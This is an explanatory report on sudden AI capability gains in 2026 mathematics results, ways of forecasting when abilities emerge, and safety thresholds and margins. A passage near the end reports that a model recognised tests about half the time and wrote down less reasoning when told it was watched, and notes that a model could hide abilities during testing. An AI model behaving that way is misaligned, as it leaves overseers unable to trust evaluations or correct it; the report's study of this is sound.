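A few months earlier, the acceleration was much harder to see. METR's *Q* (2026), a note from August, looked for changes of pace in public records of discovery. It found a sharp acceleration in reported software vulnerabilities and none in algorithm optimization, and judged mathematics to be accelerating "somewhat". On several famous lists of open problems, AI had contributed to just three solutions in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture, one problem from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green, and half of another. Green's list had previously averaged just under two solutions a year, so this was weak evidence of acceleration. Submissions of combinatorics papers had risen from 377 in January to 743 in July, but METR cautions that papers are not discoveries. METR also had AI agents collect and analyse the data, and says that mistakes probably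 remain.

METR's verdict was reasonable at the time. Anyone following the same lists would have had much stronger evidence by October.

### A threshold, or steady gains against a hard standard

Weaker models produced the first groundbreaking results, although OpenAI's account suggests a threshold, with such results beginning when it switched to a model with a loss of 0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose base model has a loss of about 0.82, solved the cycle double cover conjecture in July, and an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, helped solve the problem from Green's list. Anthropic's separately trained models also began to produce results in the same months. At most, 0.76 marks the point where such results became frequent at OpenAI.

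Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements are a poor basis for comparing models, because companies publicise successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost, the human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. For a better, controlled comparison, they chose 68 open Erdős conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in the proof-checking language Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

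Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that the ability is new, since only the newest model showed it. In repeated tests, Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so its successes were not flukes. But the gap between the models may be modest. If each of the other four models could solve 0.5% of such problems, there would still be about a one in four chance of them all scoring zero.

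Steady improvement can produce many proofs in a short time because a conjecture is either settled or not. A long proof fails if any step fails, so its chance of success follows the p^L formula. Mathematicians have already solved most of the easier problems, so even the easiest problems on a list of famous open problems are at the limit of human ability. A model that improves steadily will score zero on such a list for years and then solve many of its problems within a short time.

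The formula behind Epoch AI's index shows how this could work. Suppose that a contest problem has difficulty 0, that every open problem has difficulty 6, and that a model's ability rises by the same amount twice:

| Model's ability | Success on a contest problem | Success on an open problem | Solved out of 4,000 open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25% | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.8% | 72 |
| 4 | 98% | 12% | 477 |

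The contest score makes almost all of its gains by the second step, while the number of open problems solved grows about sevenfold with each step. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would make the rise somewhat more gradual. OpenAI's 372 results from about 4,000 problems fall between the last two rows.

General measures are consistent with this. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version. On a different general index, in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61. Mathematical ability probably improved faster than general ability, and a small gain in ability probably also made a large difference to the number of proofs, but we can't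 separate the two effects using these indexes.

### Computing power, proof checkers and the number of attempts

Some of the results were very expensive. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. It did so only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of them, so rivalry partly determined when the proof appeared.

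Most of the October results were much cheaper. They took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate costs between $100 and $1,000. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI used one model and one prompt, which told the model that it was expected to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The three-hour average covers only the successes. If the failures took as long, the total was about 32 hours of computing per result, which is still small.

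Further attempts added few solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom spent about $200,000 on more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, regardless of cost, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures instead of two. One of the extra three was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Astra made two to five attempts at each of 56 others, 172 in all, and solved none of them. Spending about eleven times as much produced only two and a half times as many solutions, which suggests that most of the gain came from a better model.

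Automatic proof checking affected which results people could trust more than which results models could find. Hindustan Times counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems at release, and Leech and colleagues put the share at 42% four days later. The model therefore found most of the solutions without a complete formal proof. According to thezvi, OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean proofs.

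The checker was indispensable for the Riemann hypothesis because no human referee could have checked the proof. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A day after the proof's release, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library announced "full confidence" in it, Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale*.

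A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof is valid for the statement it is given, but not that the statement matches the original problem. In late November, a volunteer website called Left to Solve let people point their AI agents at open problems, and within days it reported 2,616 solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that some of the proofs were valid but answered questions that people had translated into Lean incorrectly, and that many of the problems were minor ones about number sequences.

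The October release contained so many results largely because OpenAI tried so many problems. It posed about 4,000 and reported results on 372, or 9%. Leech and colleagues note that only 63% of those count as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems posed. Had OpenAI posed 40 problems, it would have expected two or three complete solutions, which would have been minor news. OpenAI also published weeks of work on one day, which made the change look more abrupt than it was. But a larger number of attempts can't explain why 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in half a year. People had worked on those for decades, and OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year.

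### What people saw coming

People who used AI for mathematics every day noticed it improving in stages. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) remembers language models as "toys" in 2024 and "interesting toys" in summer 2025. By early autumn they were sometimes useful, by late autumn they could do a lot, and in early 2026 the reaction was "holy god". Epoch AI's mathematics index had already been rising faster since reasoning models arrived, and AI's successes on the Olympiad, the small Erdős problems and the unit distance conjecture came in roughly ascending order of difficulty.

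Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in stages. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in early September that an unreleased Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work related to the hypothesis. The 7/8 result came a month later, and the full proof about six weeks after that. These signs were public, but they came so close together that they left little time to react.

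A small forecasting market offers mild evidence that people underestimated the pace. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 13% chance that an AI would solve one before 2027. The conjectures come from a Wikipedia list that includes the Riemann hypothesis. By April, after the first Erdős results, the chance had risen to 29%, so the early signs moved the forecast in the right direction. The evidence is only mild because about 20 people had traded in the market, and events with a 13% chance do sometimes happen.

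The mathematician Terence Tao came closer when he told Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* in December 2025 that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile, within "the next few years". He was right about the pattern, and the sweep began within a year. In August 2026, Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would settle about 99% of current open questions by the end of the year, which now looks very unlikely.

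Experts were much less prepared for particular results than for AI's general improvement in mathematics, and could not tell which theorem it would prove next. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought the 7/8 theorem was "complete science fiction". Frank Calegari, another number theorist, described it as a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

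### Whether other fields will follow

Mathematics has an unusual combination of advantages for AI. A proof needs no laboratory, a computer can check it, and mathematicians have written down thousands of precise questions that nobody has answered. Software security shares most of these advantages, since it is clear whether a program breaks, and METR found the sharpest acceleration there. The number of vulnerabilities reported in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026.

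METR's findings on optimization seemed to show that checkable answers were not enough to speed up progress. One measure it tracked was the exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent by only 0.0024, to about 2.371, and METR saw no sign of acceleration. Two months later, OpenAI's release lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as the previous six combined. The result has no practical use yet, but it shows that slow past progress can be a poor predictor of the following months.

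Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could be next. He argues that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and that a rapid series of advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. He concedes, though, that progress in pretraining depends more on experiments than progress in mathematics does. The public evidence was much weaker as of August. In a long-running contest to train a small model as fast as possible, METR found five contributions credited to AI, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. METR also notes that companies may be keeping their best discoveries private.

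AI has already made similar progress in theoretical physics on questions with definite answers. Suvrat Raju and colleagues asked physicists for unpublished problems that would take a top researcher about a day. In September, leading models solved about 60% of them. When the researchers had completed the set, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%, and its score rose to 49 out of 50 after it pointed out errors in the human-written answers. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* adds that physics as a whole may not follow mathematics, because it depends on experiments and its biggest questions are often too vague to pose as exact problems.

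The same limit applies within mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom's test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find good ones. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it. dynomight estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive, even though it can now do in minutes some tasks that used to take him hours.

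## Whether a jump can be predicted before it happens

In 2025, some mathematicians expected AI to settle open problems soon, but hardly anyone could say which ones or when. A useful forecast must be made before the result and specify both the ability and when, or in which model, it will appear. Researchers have tried to make such forecasts using the scores of weaker models, small models trained on the task, rare successes and signals inside the network. Experts and amateurs have also made guesses, many of which can now be checked.

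### Extrapolating from weaker models

The simplest method is to plot benchmark scores against training computation and extend the curve to a larger model. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a 2024 study by Owen found that an S-shaped curve gives the most accurate predictions. But outsiders often don't know how much computation a company used, and a company with better data gets better performance from the same amount.

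Yangjun Ruan and colleagues avoided both problems in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by using scores on other benchmarks in place of computation. They collected seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models and condensed each model's scores into a short list of numbers, s, that describes its general abilities. For each task they then fitted a curve of the form

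score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · s + c)))

where w and c are constants for that task. They fitted the curves to weaker models only and checked the predictions against stronger ones. The predictions were more accurate than those based on computation or number of parameters.

An S-curve fitted to early scores can predict a jump that a straight line would miss, but a small change in those scores can greatly change the forecast. Suppose one model scores 2% on a 100-question test and the next scores 5%. If ability rises by the same amount three more times, a straight line predicts 14%, while the S-curve predicts 47%. But if the first model had answered one more question correctly and scored 3%, the S-curve would predict only 21%. Early forecasts therefore need tests with many questions.

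The method also needs scores above the level of guessing. Karnofsky's *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) gives the example of Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to. In 2016 the best entries for a cash prize that required 90% accuracy barely beat chance, so forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from. By 2019 AI systems had reached 90%, although researchers suspected that they were exploiting quirks in the questions.

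Current successors to these methods mostly extrapolate from past scores. Epoch AI judged the curves in its April 2026 comparison mainly by their errors over the following six months. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the best one, so the group could not determine a growth rate. Such curves are a reasonable basis for forecasting the next model or two, but not for predicting when an ability several years away will arrive.

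### Why a known loss does not give a known score

Companies can predict a model's loss before they train it, but converting that loss into a test score is difficult, partly because small errors in predicted accuracy grow with the length of the task. If a company expects its next model to get 99% of steps right and the true figure is 98%, it will forecast a score of 13% on a task that requires 200 correct steps, and the model will score 2%.

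In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues described another problem with multiple-choice tests. The loss depends only on the probability a model gives the right answer, but the grade also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. A model that gives the right option 30% and splits the rest evenly among three others answers correctly. A larger model might give the right option 35% and one wrong option 40%. Its loss is lower, but its grade falls from 1 to 0. Forecasting the grade therefore requires predicting how the probability of every option changes with scale.

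As Krakauer and colleagues point out, there is also no theory that lets anyone predict which tasks a language model will manage simply by getting larger and which need a change in the network's internal structure.

### Training small models on the task

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a way to detect an ability early, which Barez and colleagues summarise in their survey. Researchers give small models extra training on the task, called fine-tuning. The ability then appears in smaller models than it otherwise would, and the more examples the models get, the smaller they can be and still show it. Researchers measure this relationship and extend it to estimate how large a model must be to show the ability with little or no fine-tuning.

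For example, models might need 1 unit of training computation to learn a task from 10,000 examples, 4 units to learn it from 1,000 and 16 units to learn it from 100. The pattern suggests they would need 64 units to learn it from 10 examples, few enough to fit in a prompt. A researcher whose largest model used 16 units could predict that a model trained with four times as much computation would do the task with prompting alone.

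Snell and colleagues could predict jumps only up to about four times the computation of the models they tested. At that range, a forecast from the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 would have reached about 52 billion parameters, well short of the 175-billion-parameter version that got 80% of three-digit sums right. The researcher also needs to know which task to test and have examples to train on. Such examples exist for arithmetic, but not for an open conjecture or a kind of cyberattack that no one has invented.

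### Rare answers and many queries

A model that almost never does something in testing may still do it often once millions of people use it. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Jones and colleagues (2025) for predicting such behavior. Testers measure how likely each query in a small sample is to produce a harmful answer, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. They then use the most dangerous queries to predict the risk with more queries, because the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows.

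Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries produces a harmful answer once in a billion tries, the worst of 10,000 once in a million, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten thousand. The number of zeros falls by a third each time. If this continues, the worst of a million queries will produce that answer about once in 470 tries. Jones and colleagues could extrapolate this way to as many as a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

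This method predicts what an existing model will do when more people use it, not what the next model will be able to do. Rare successes can hint at the next model's abilities, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may have a successor that solves it often. But at that rate, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At the $300 limit per attempt that Epoch AI set for its Erdős problems, that could cost $900,000 for a single problem.

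### Signals inside the network

In grokking, a network builds a general method long before its test scores improve, so measurements inside the network could in principle give the earliest warning. Barez and colleagues list several similar cases outside grokking, including circuits for recalling facts that form while a model's factual knowledge seems to have stopped improving. But they found that nearly all the evidence came from researchers who had studied the finished network, worked out what to measure, and then looked for it at earlier stages of training.

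*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports one of the few forecasts made in advance. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting values, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue repeated sequences, the job of an induction head. The first component of an induction head looks back at the previous token. Howe predicted that the jump would come 975 training steps after this component became active, give or take 150.

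The jumps came anywhere between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a 300-step window was narrow enough to be a meaningful forecast. The forecast was right for all 15 runs that Howe had kept back for testing. Howe then froze the rule and tried it on new runs, where it was right for all ten with a wider network and nine of ten with a different artificial language. The training loss put the runs in the right order equally well, but it gave only about 50 steps' notice, by which time the jump had begun.

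Howe also tried to break the rule. In one language, looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason, so the component formed even in networks that could never learn to continue the sequences. The alarm went off in all ten of these networks, but requiring a slight improvement in behaviour as well as the internal signal removed the false alarms. The 975-step gap more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training. A proportional rule did better, with the jump coming at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off across 80 runs.

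These are good forecasts of one simple ability in tiny networks, but they were possible only because researchers already knew how induction heads work. For most kinds of reasoning, nobody knows which component to watch. Howe also tested a signal that doesn't require this knowledge. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but in a follow-up test it also appeared in networks that never acquired the ability.

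### The elicitation gap

A forecast can also fail because the test it relies on understates what current models can do. A test measures only what the testers managed to draw out with their prompts, tools and training. The difference between that and what the model could do with better methods is called the elicitation gap. Although a high score shows that the model has an ability, a low score may only mean that nobody has found a way to use it.

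New methods have often revealed abilities in models that were already trained. Chain-of-thought prompting did so for arithmetic word problems, and two software settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Reinforcement learning may have revealed much more, since much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 on Epoch AI's capability index came from it. At the recent pace, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress. A 2024 test of GPT-4o missed most of that difference if reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, and less of it if reinforcement learning adds new ones.

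In experiments on small models, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns a model had learned late in training and inserted them into a copy from earlier in training. The earlier copy could then do a task it had been failing. So it already had the other parts it needed, though a test at that stage would not have revealed them. This method can't forecast a jump because it requires the later model.

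How large the gap can be depends partly on whether an ability is absent or only hidden. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and attackers struggled to elicit it by fine-tuning. Training a finished model to "forget" the same material may only suppress it. Both kinds of model might fail a test of dangerous knowledge, but the one trained to forget could pass after a little extra training.

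Testers can get a better measure of a model's full ability by fine-tuning it and giving it good tools first, but they can't use a technique that nobody has invented. Developers who have promised to act at a given level of ability therefore need a safety margin below it. To set the size of that margin, they have to forecast how much future methods will add to today's model.

### How forecasters did up to 2025

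Early forecasts of AI benchmarks were mostly too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 with professional forecasters. Progress on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU, was much faster than they expected. Progress also beat the forecasters' expectations by a wide margin in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

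In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) did worse than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
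| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

The forecasts for 2025 were much better. A survey that opened at the end of 2024 asked 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, to predict the best benchmark scores a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

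| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to about 72% for SWE-bench Verified and 24% for FrontierMath, so people who answered later had an easier forecast to make. Some of those who underestimated Cybench scores did not extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because of the attention they would attract.

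Forecasts of events were less accurate. The median forecaster expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many of them doubted that models could usefully help people without expert training. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

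### The record for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 were again mostly too low. In April, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

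The experts' answer implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's estimate from March 2025 and already out of date. If it doubled every 3.6 months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to between seven and eight hours by December. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours only by 2030. Even if the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach that length in autumn 2027, so the long-range forecast was more cautious than the short-range one.

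Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6% chance each year, but it happened within a year. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

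Todd also predicted in August 2025 that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group forecast the 2025 figure almost exactly. Half of that group expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so its members were more used to the idea of fast progress than most experts.

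Other forecasts overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, in which AI automates its own development in 2027. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed they had described, and later revised the estimate to about 75%. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

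Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 had more mixed results. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed ten predictions in August, five given an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, both on the 80% list. She was not sure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding. She thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

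### What has predicted better than guesswork

Extending the recent trend has worked better than most expert judgement. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that continued the trend. Only 38 questions had answers by mid-2025, and many concerned slow-moving subjects such as energy, which favours the formula. But Todd also recommends extending the recent trend for AI, after reviewing his own mistakes. He had forecast progress halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it, and progress continued at the faster rate.

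He was also wrong to think in percentage points. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 18%, so a doubling of a tiny score is a significant warning. People who notice only that the score is still below 5% will be surprised by how much it has risen a year later.

The median of a group has also been more accurate than most of its members, by about one standard deviation in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters' views about the distant future seem to matter much less. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in the 2025 survey, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Todd finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

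Surveys of researchers about distant dates deserve less trust. In a 2016 survey, researchers saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the survey of late 2024, that date had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. But when the latest survey asked when machines could do every occupation, the researchers' answer was 2098. The two questions are so similar that a 56-year difference suggests many researchers had no settled view.

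Trend lines are least useful when the method of building AI changes. Extending the earlier trend on ARC-AGI-1, for example, would not have predicted the o3 preview's score. People can sometimes predict such changes by reasoning about the technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) cites a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents. All of that happened, but his predictions about propaganda and a politically divided internet mostly failed.

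Nardo expects forecasting to get harder because politics and the economy increasingly shape how AI develops, and no graph shows whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI. If governments or companies agree to slow down, when the next ability appears will depend on that decision as well as on the trend.

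## Rules that depend on knowing when a capability arrives

Forecasters can extend a known trend by a model or two, but they rarely know which ability will come next. Governments and companies still have to write safety rules that take effect in time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called this the "unexpected capabilities problem". A developer may unexpectedly train a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer may also not notice the ability, because people keep finding new abilities in finished models through extra training, tools and better prompts.

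Discovering a capability late matters more because companies cannot reliably contain a model after releasing it. Users find ways around the safeguards, and anyone who steals or downloads a model's parameters can run it without the developer's permission. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the longer paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager therefore call for intensive testing before and after release.

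In the longer paper, Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating models that could have dangerous abilities, as well as those known to have them. To find such models, they suggested starting with those trained with a very large amount of computation, but warned that better data and algorithms would make computation only a rough guide.

### Thresholds based on computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so a regulator doesn't need to predict when a particular ability will appear. These rules work whether abilities arrive gradually or suddenly, provided that the dangerous ones appear only in models above the threshold.

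That condition now looks doubtful. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any one training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Companies still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, but lawmakers can learn much less from the size of a single run than they hoped.

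Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the training-compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects this to affect the company more than most rivals because he believes its training is more efficient. The change would therefore probably burden Anthropic itself.

A lower computation threshold would help for a while. If developers each year need only a third as much computation as the year before to produce the same ability, one that took 10²⁶ operations would take less than 10²⁵ after about two years. If they need only a sixth as much, the same drop would take about 15 months. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would also cover more weak models from less efficient developers.

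Training computation is also a poor guide to what a model can do with more time to answer. The o3 preview solved more ARC puzzles when it had more computation per puzzle, but a rule that counts only training operations would treat the two setups the same.

### Thresholds based on tested abilities

Many developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities in advance. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, a company could have novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises the success rate.

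Frameworks like these often include a promise to act if a test finds the ability. A company might promise not to release such a model until its safeguards can withstand expert attack. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy points out that people with very different expectations about AI progress can support conditional promises, because they take effect only once a model reaches the threshold.

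Karnofsky, who has promoted "if-then" commitments of this kind, says it is hard to regulate a risk that doesn't exist yet, but if governments wait until a risk is well understood, it may already be too high. With such a commitment, a company can decide early how it will respond and take on most of the burden only if the ability appears.

Testing for a threshold works best when an ability grows gradually, because testers can watch a model get closer to it. If the ability grows steeply, they have to test more often, and if nobody has thought of it, they have no test to run. A possible example of an ability nobody had thought of came in early December 2026, when three US agencies published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Apple and Google, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.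 In *AI #197*, thezvi had not yet covered the episode in full, but concluded from it that AI will gain abilities people were not considering in advance.

A test can also fail because the model recognises it. METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and 36 tests of their capabilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This problem mainly affects tests of how a model behaves, but a model could also stay below a capability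 threshold by hiding an ability during a test.

Even an honest measurement may not show when a model crossed a threshold. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up included values above and below the company's warning level. With a range like that, a company and an outsider could reasonably disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. A rule should therefore state whether it applies when the best estimate reaches the threshold or when the upper end of the range does. Using the upper end triggers the rule earlier but will cause more false alarms.

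Voluntary commitments are also easy to change. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI updated its framework in 2025 to say it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Laws are harder to change, but companies can comply with them on paper. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and worries that a less careful company could game any required report.

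### How large a safety margin has to be

Because companies need time to respond, they have to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to strengthen its security and build safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and finishes its response six months after that, so the ability has nine months to grow. If it doubles every m months, it grows by a factor of

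2^(9/m)

If the capability doubles every seven months, as METR estimated in March 2025, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/7), or about 2.4, in nine months. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7. The company must set its trigger below the dangerous level by that factor.

Suppose the company considers a model dangerous once its time horizon reaches 100 hours. It should start acting at about 41 hours if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or at about 18 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, so the company could still wait under the older seven-month estimate but should already have started under the newer one.

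The margin depends on the testing schedule and the response time:

| Time between tests | Time needed to respond | Margin at 7-month doubling | Margin at 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 month | 6 months | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 months | 12 months | 4.4 times | 18 times |

More frequent tests help, but they can't eliminate the time it takes to respond. Safeguards that companies prepare in advance are therefore very valuable, and a fix that takes years, such as replacing encryption across the internet, requires an enormous margin. The margin also depends heavily on the growth rate. If the doubling time halves, the margin is squared, so 5.7 becomes 32. A company that bases its margin on last year's trend could have far too little if AI is speeding up AI research.

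The calculation leaves out two further sources of error, the elicitation gap and measurement error. If new tools could double a model's horizon, the company would have to halve its trigger again, from 18 hours to about nine. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that the true horizon could have been more than five times the estimate, which alone would use up almost the whole margin.

The company also has to measure something that doubles at a steady rate. If the danger is a 50-step cyberattack and the company considers a 50% success rate dangerous, dividing 50% by 5.7 puts the trigger at about 9%. By the p^L formula, a 9% success rate means an error on 4.7% of steps, and a 50% success rate means an error on 1.4%. If the error rate halves every 3.6 months, the model goes from 9% to 50% in a little over six months, but the company needs nine. A better trigger would use the length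 of attack that the model completes half the time, which doubles whenever the error rate halves. The company would act when that length reaches about nine steps, at which point the model still completes the full attack less than 2% of the time.

### Why a margin fails when the curve jumps

Setting a trigger below the dangerous level assumes that the ability grows at a known rate between tests. If a model scores zero in January and its successor scores 80% in April, the company learns in April that the new model has passed both the trigger and the dangerous level. If the safeguards take six months to build, they won't be ready until October. Lowering the trigger would not have helped, because no tested model scored between zero and 80%.

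Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games, came close to this in 2026. If a score of 50% had been dangerous and the trigger had been 9%, the best score would still have been below the trigger when GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and GPT-6 Astra would have passed the dangerous level in September. A company that needed six months to respond would have had about two. Puzzle games are harmless, but nothing about them suggests that a dangerous ability would improve more slowly.

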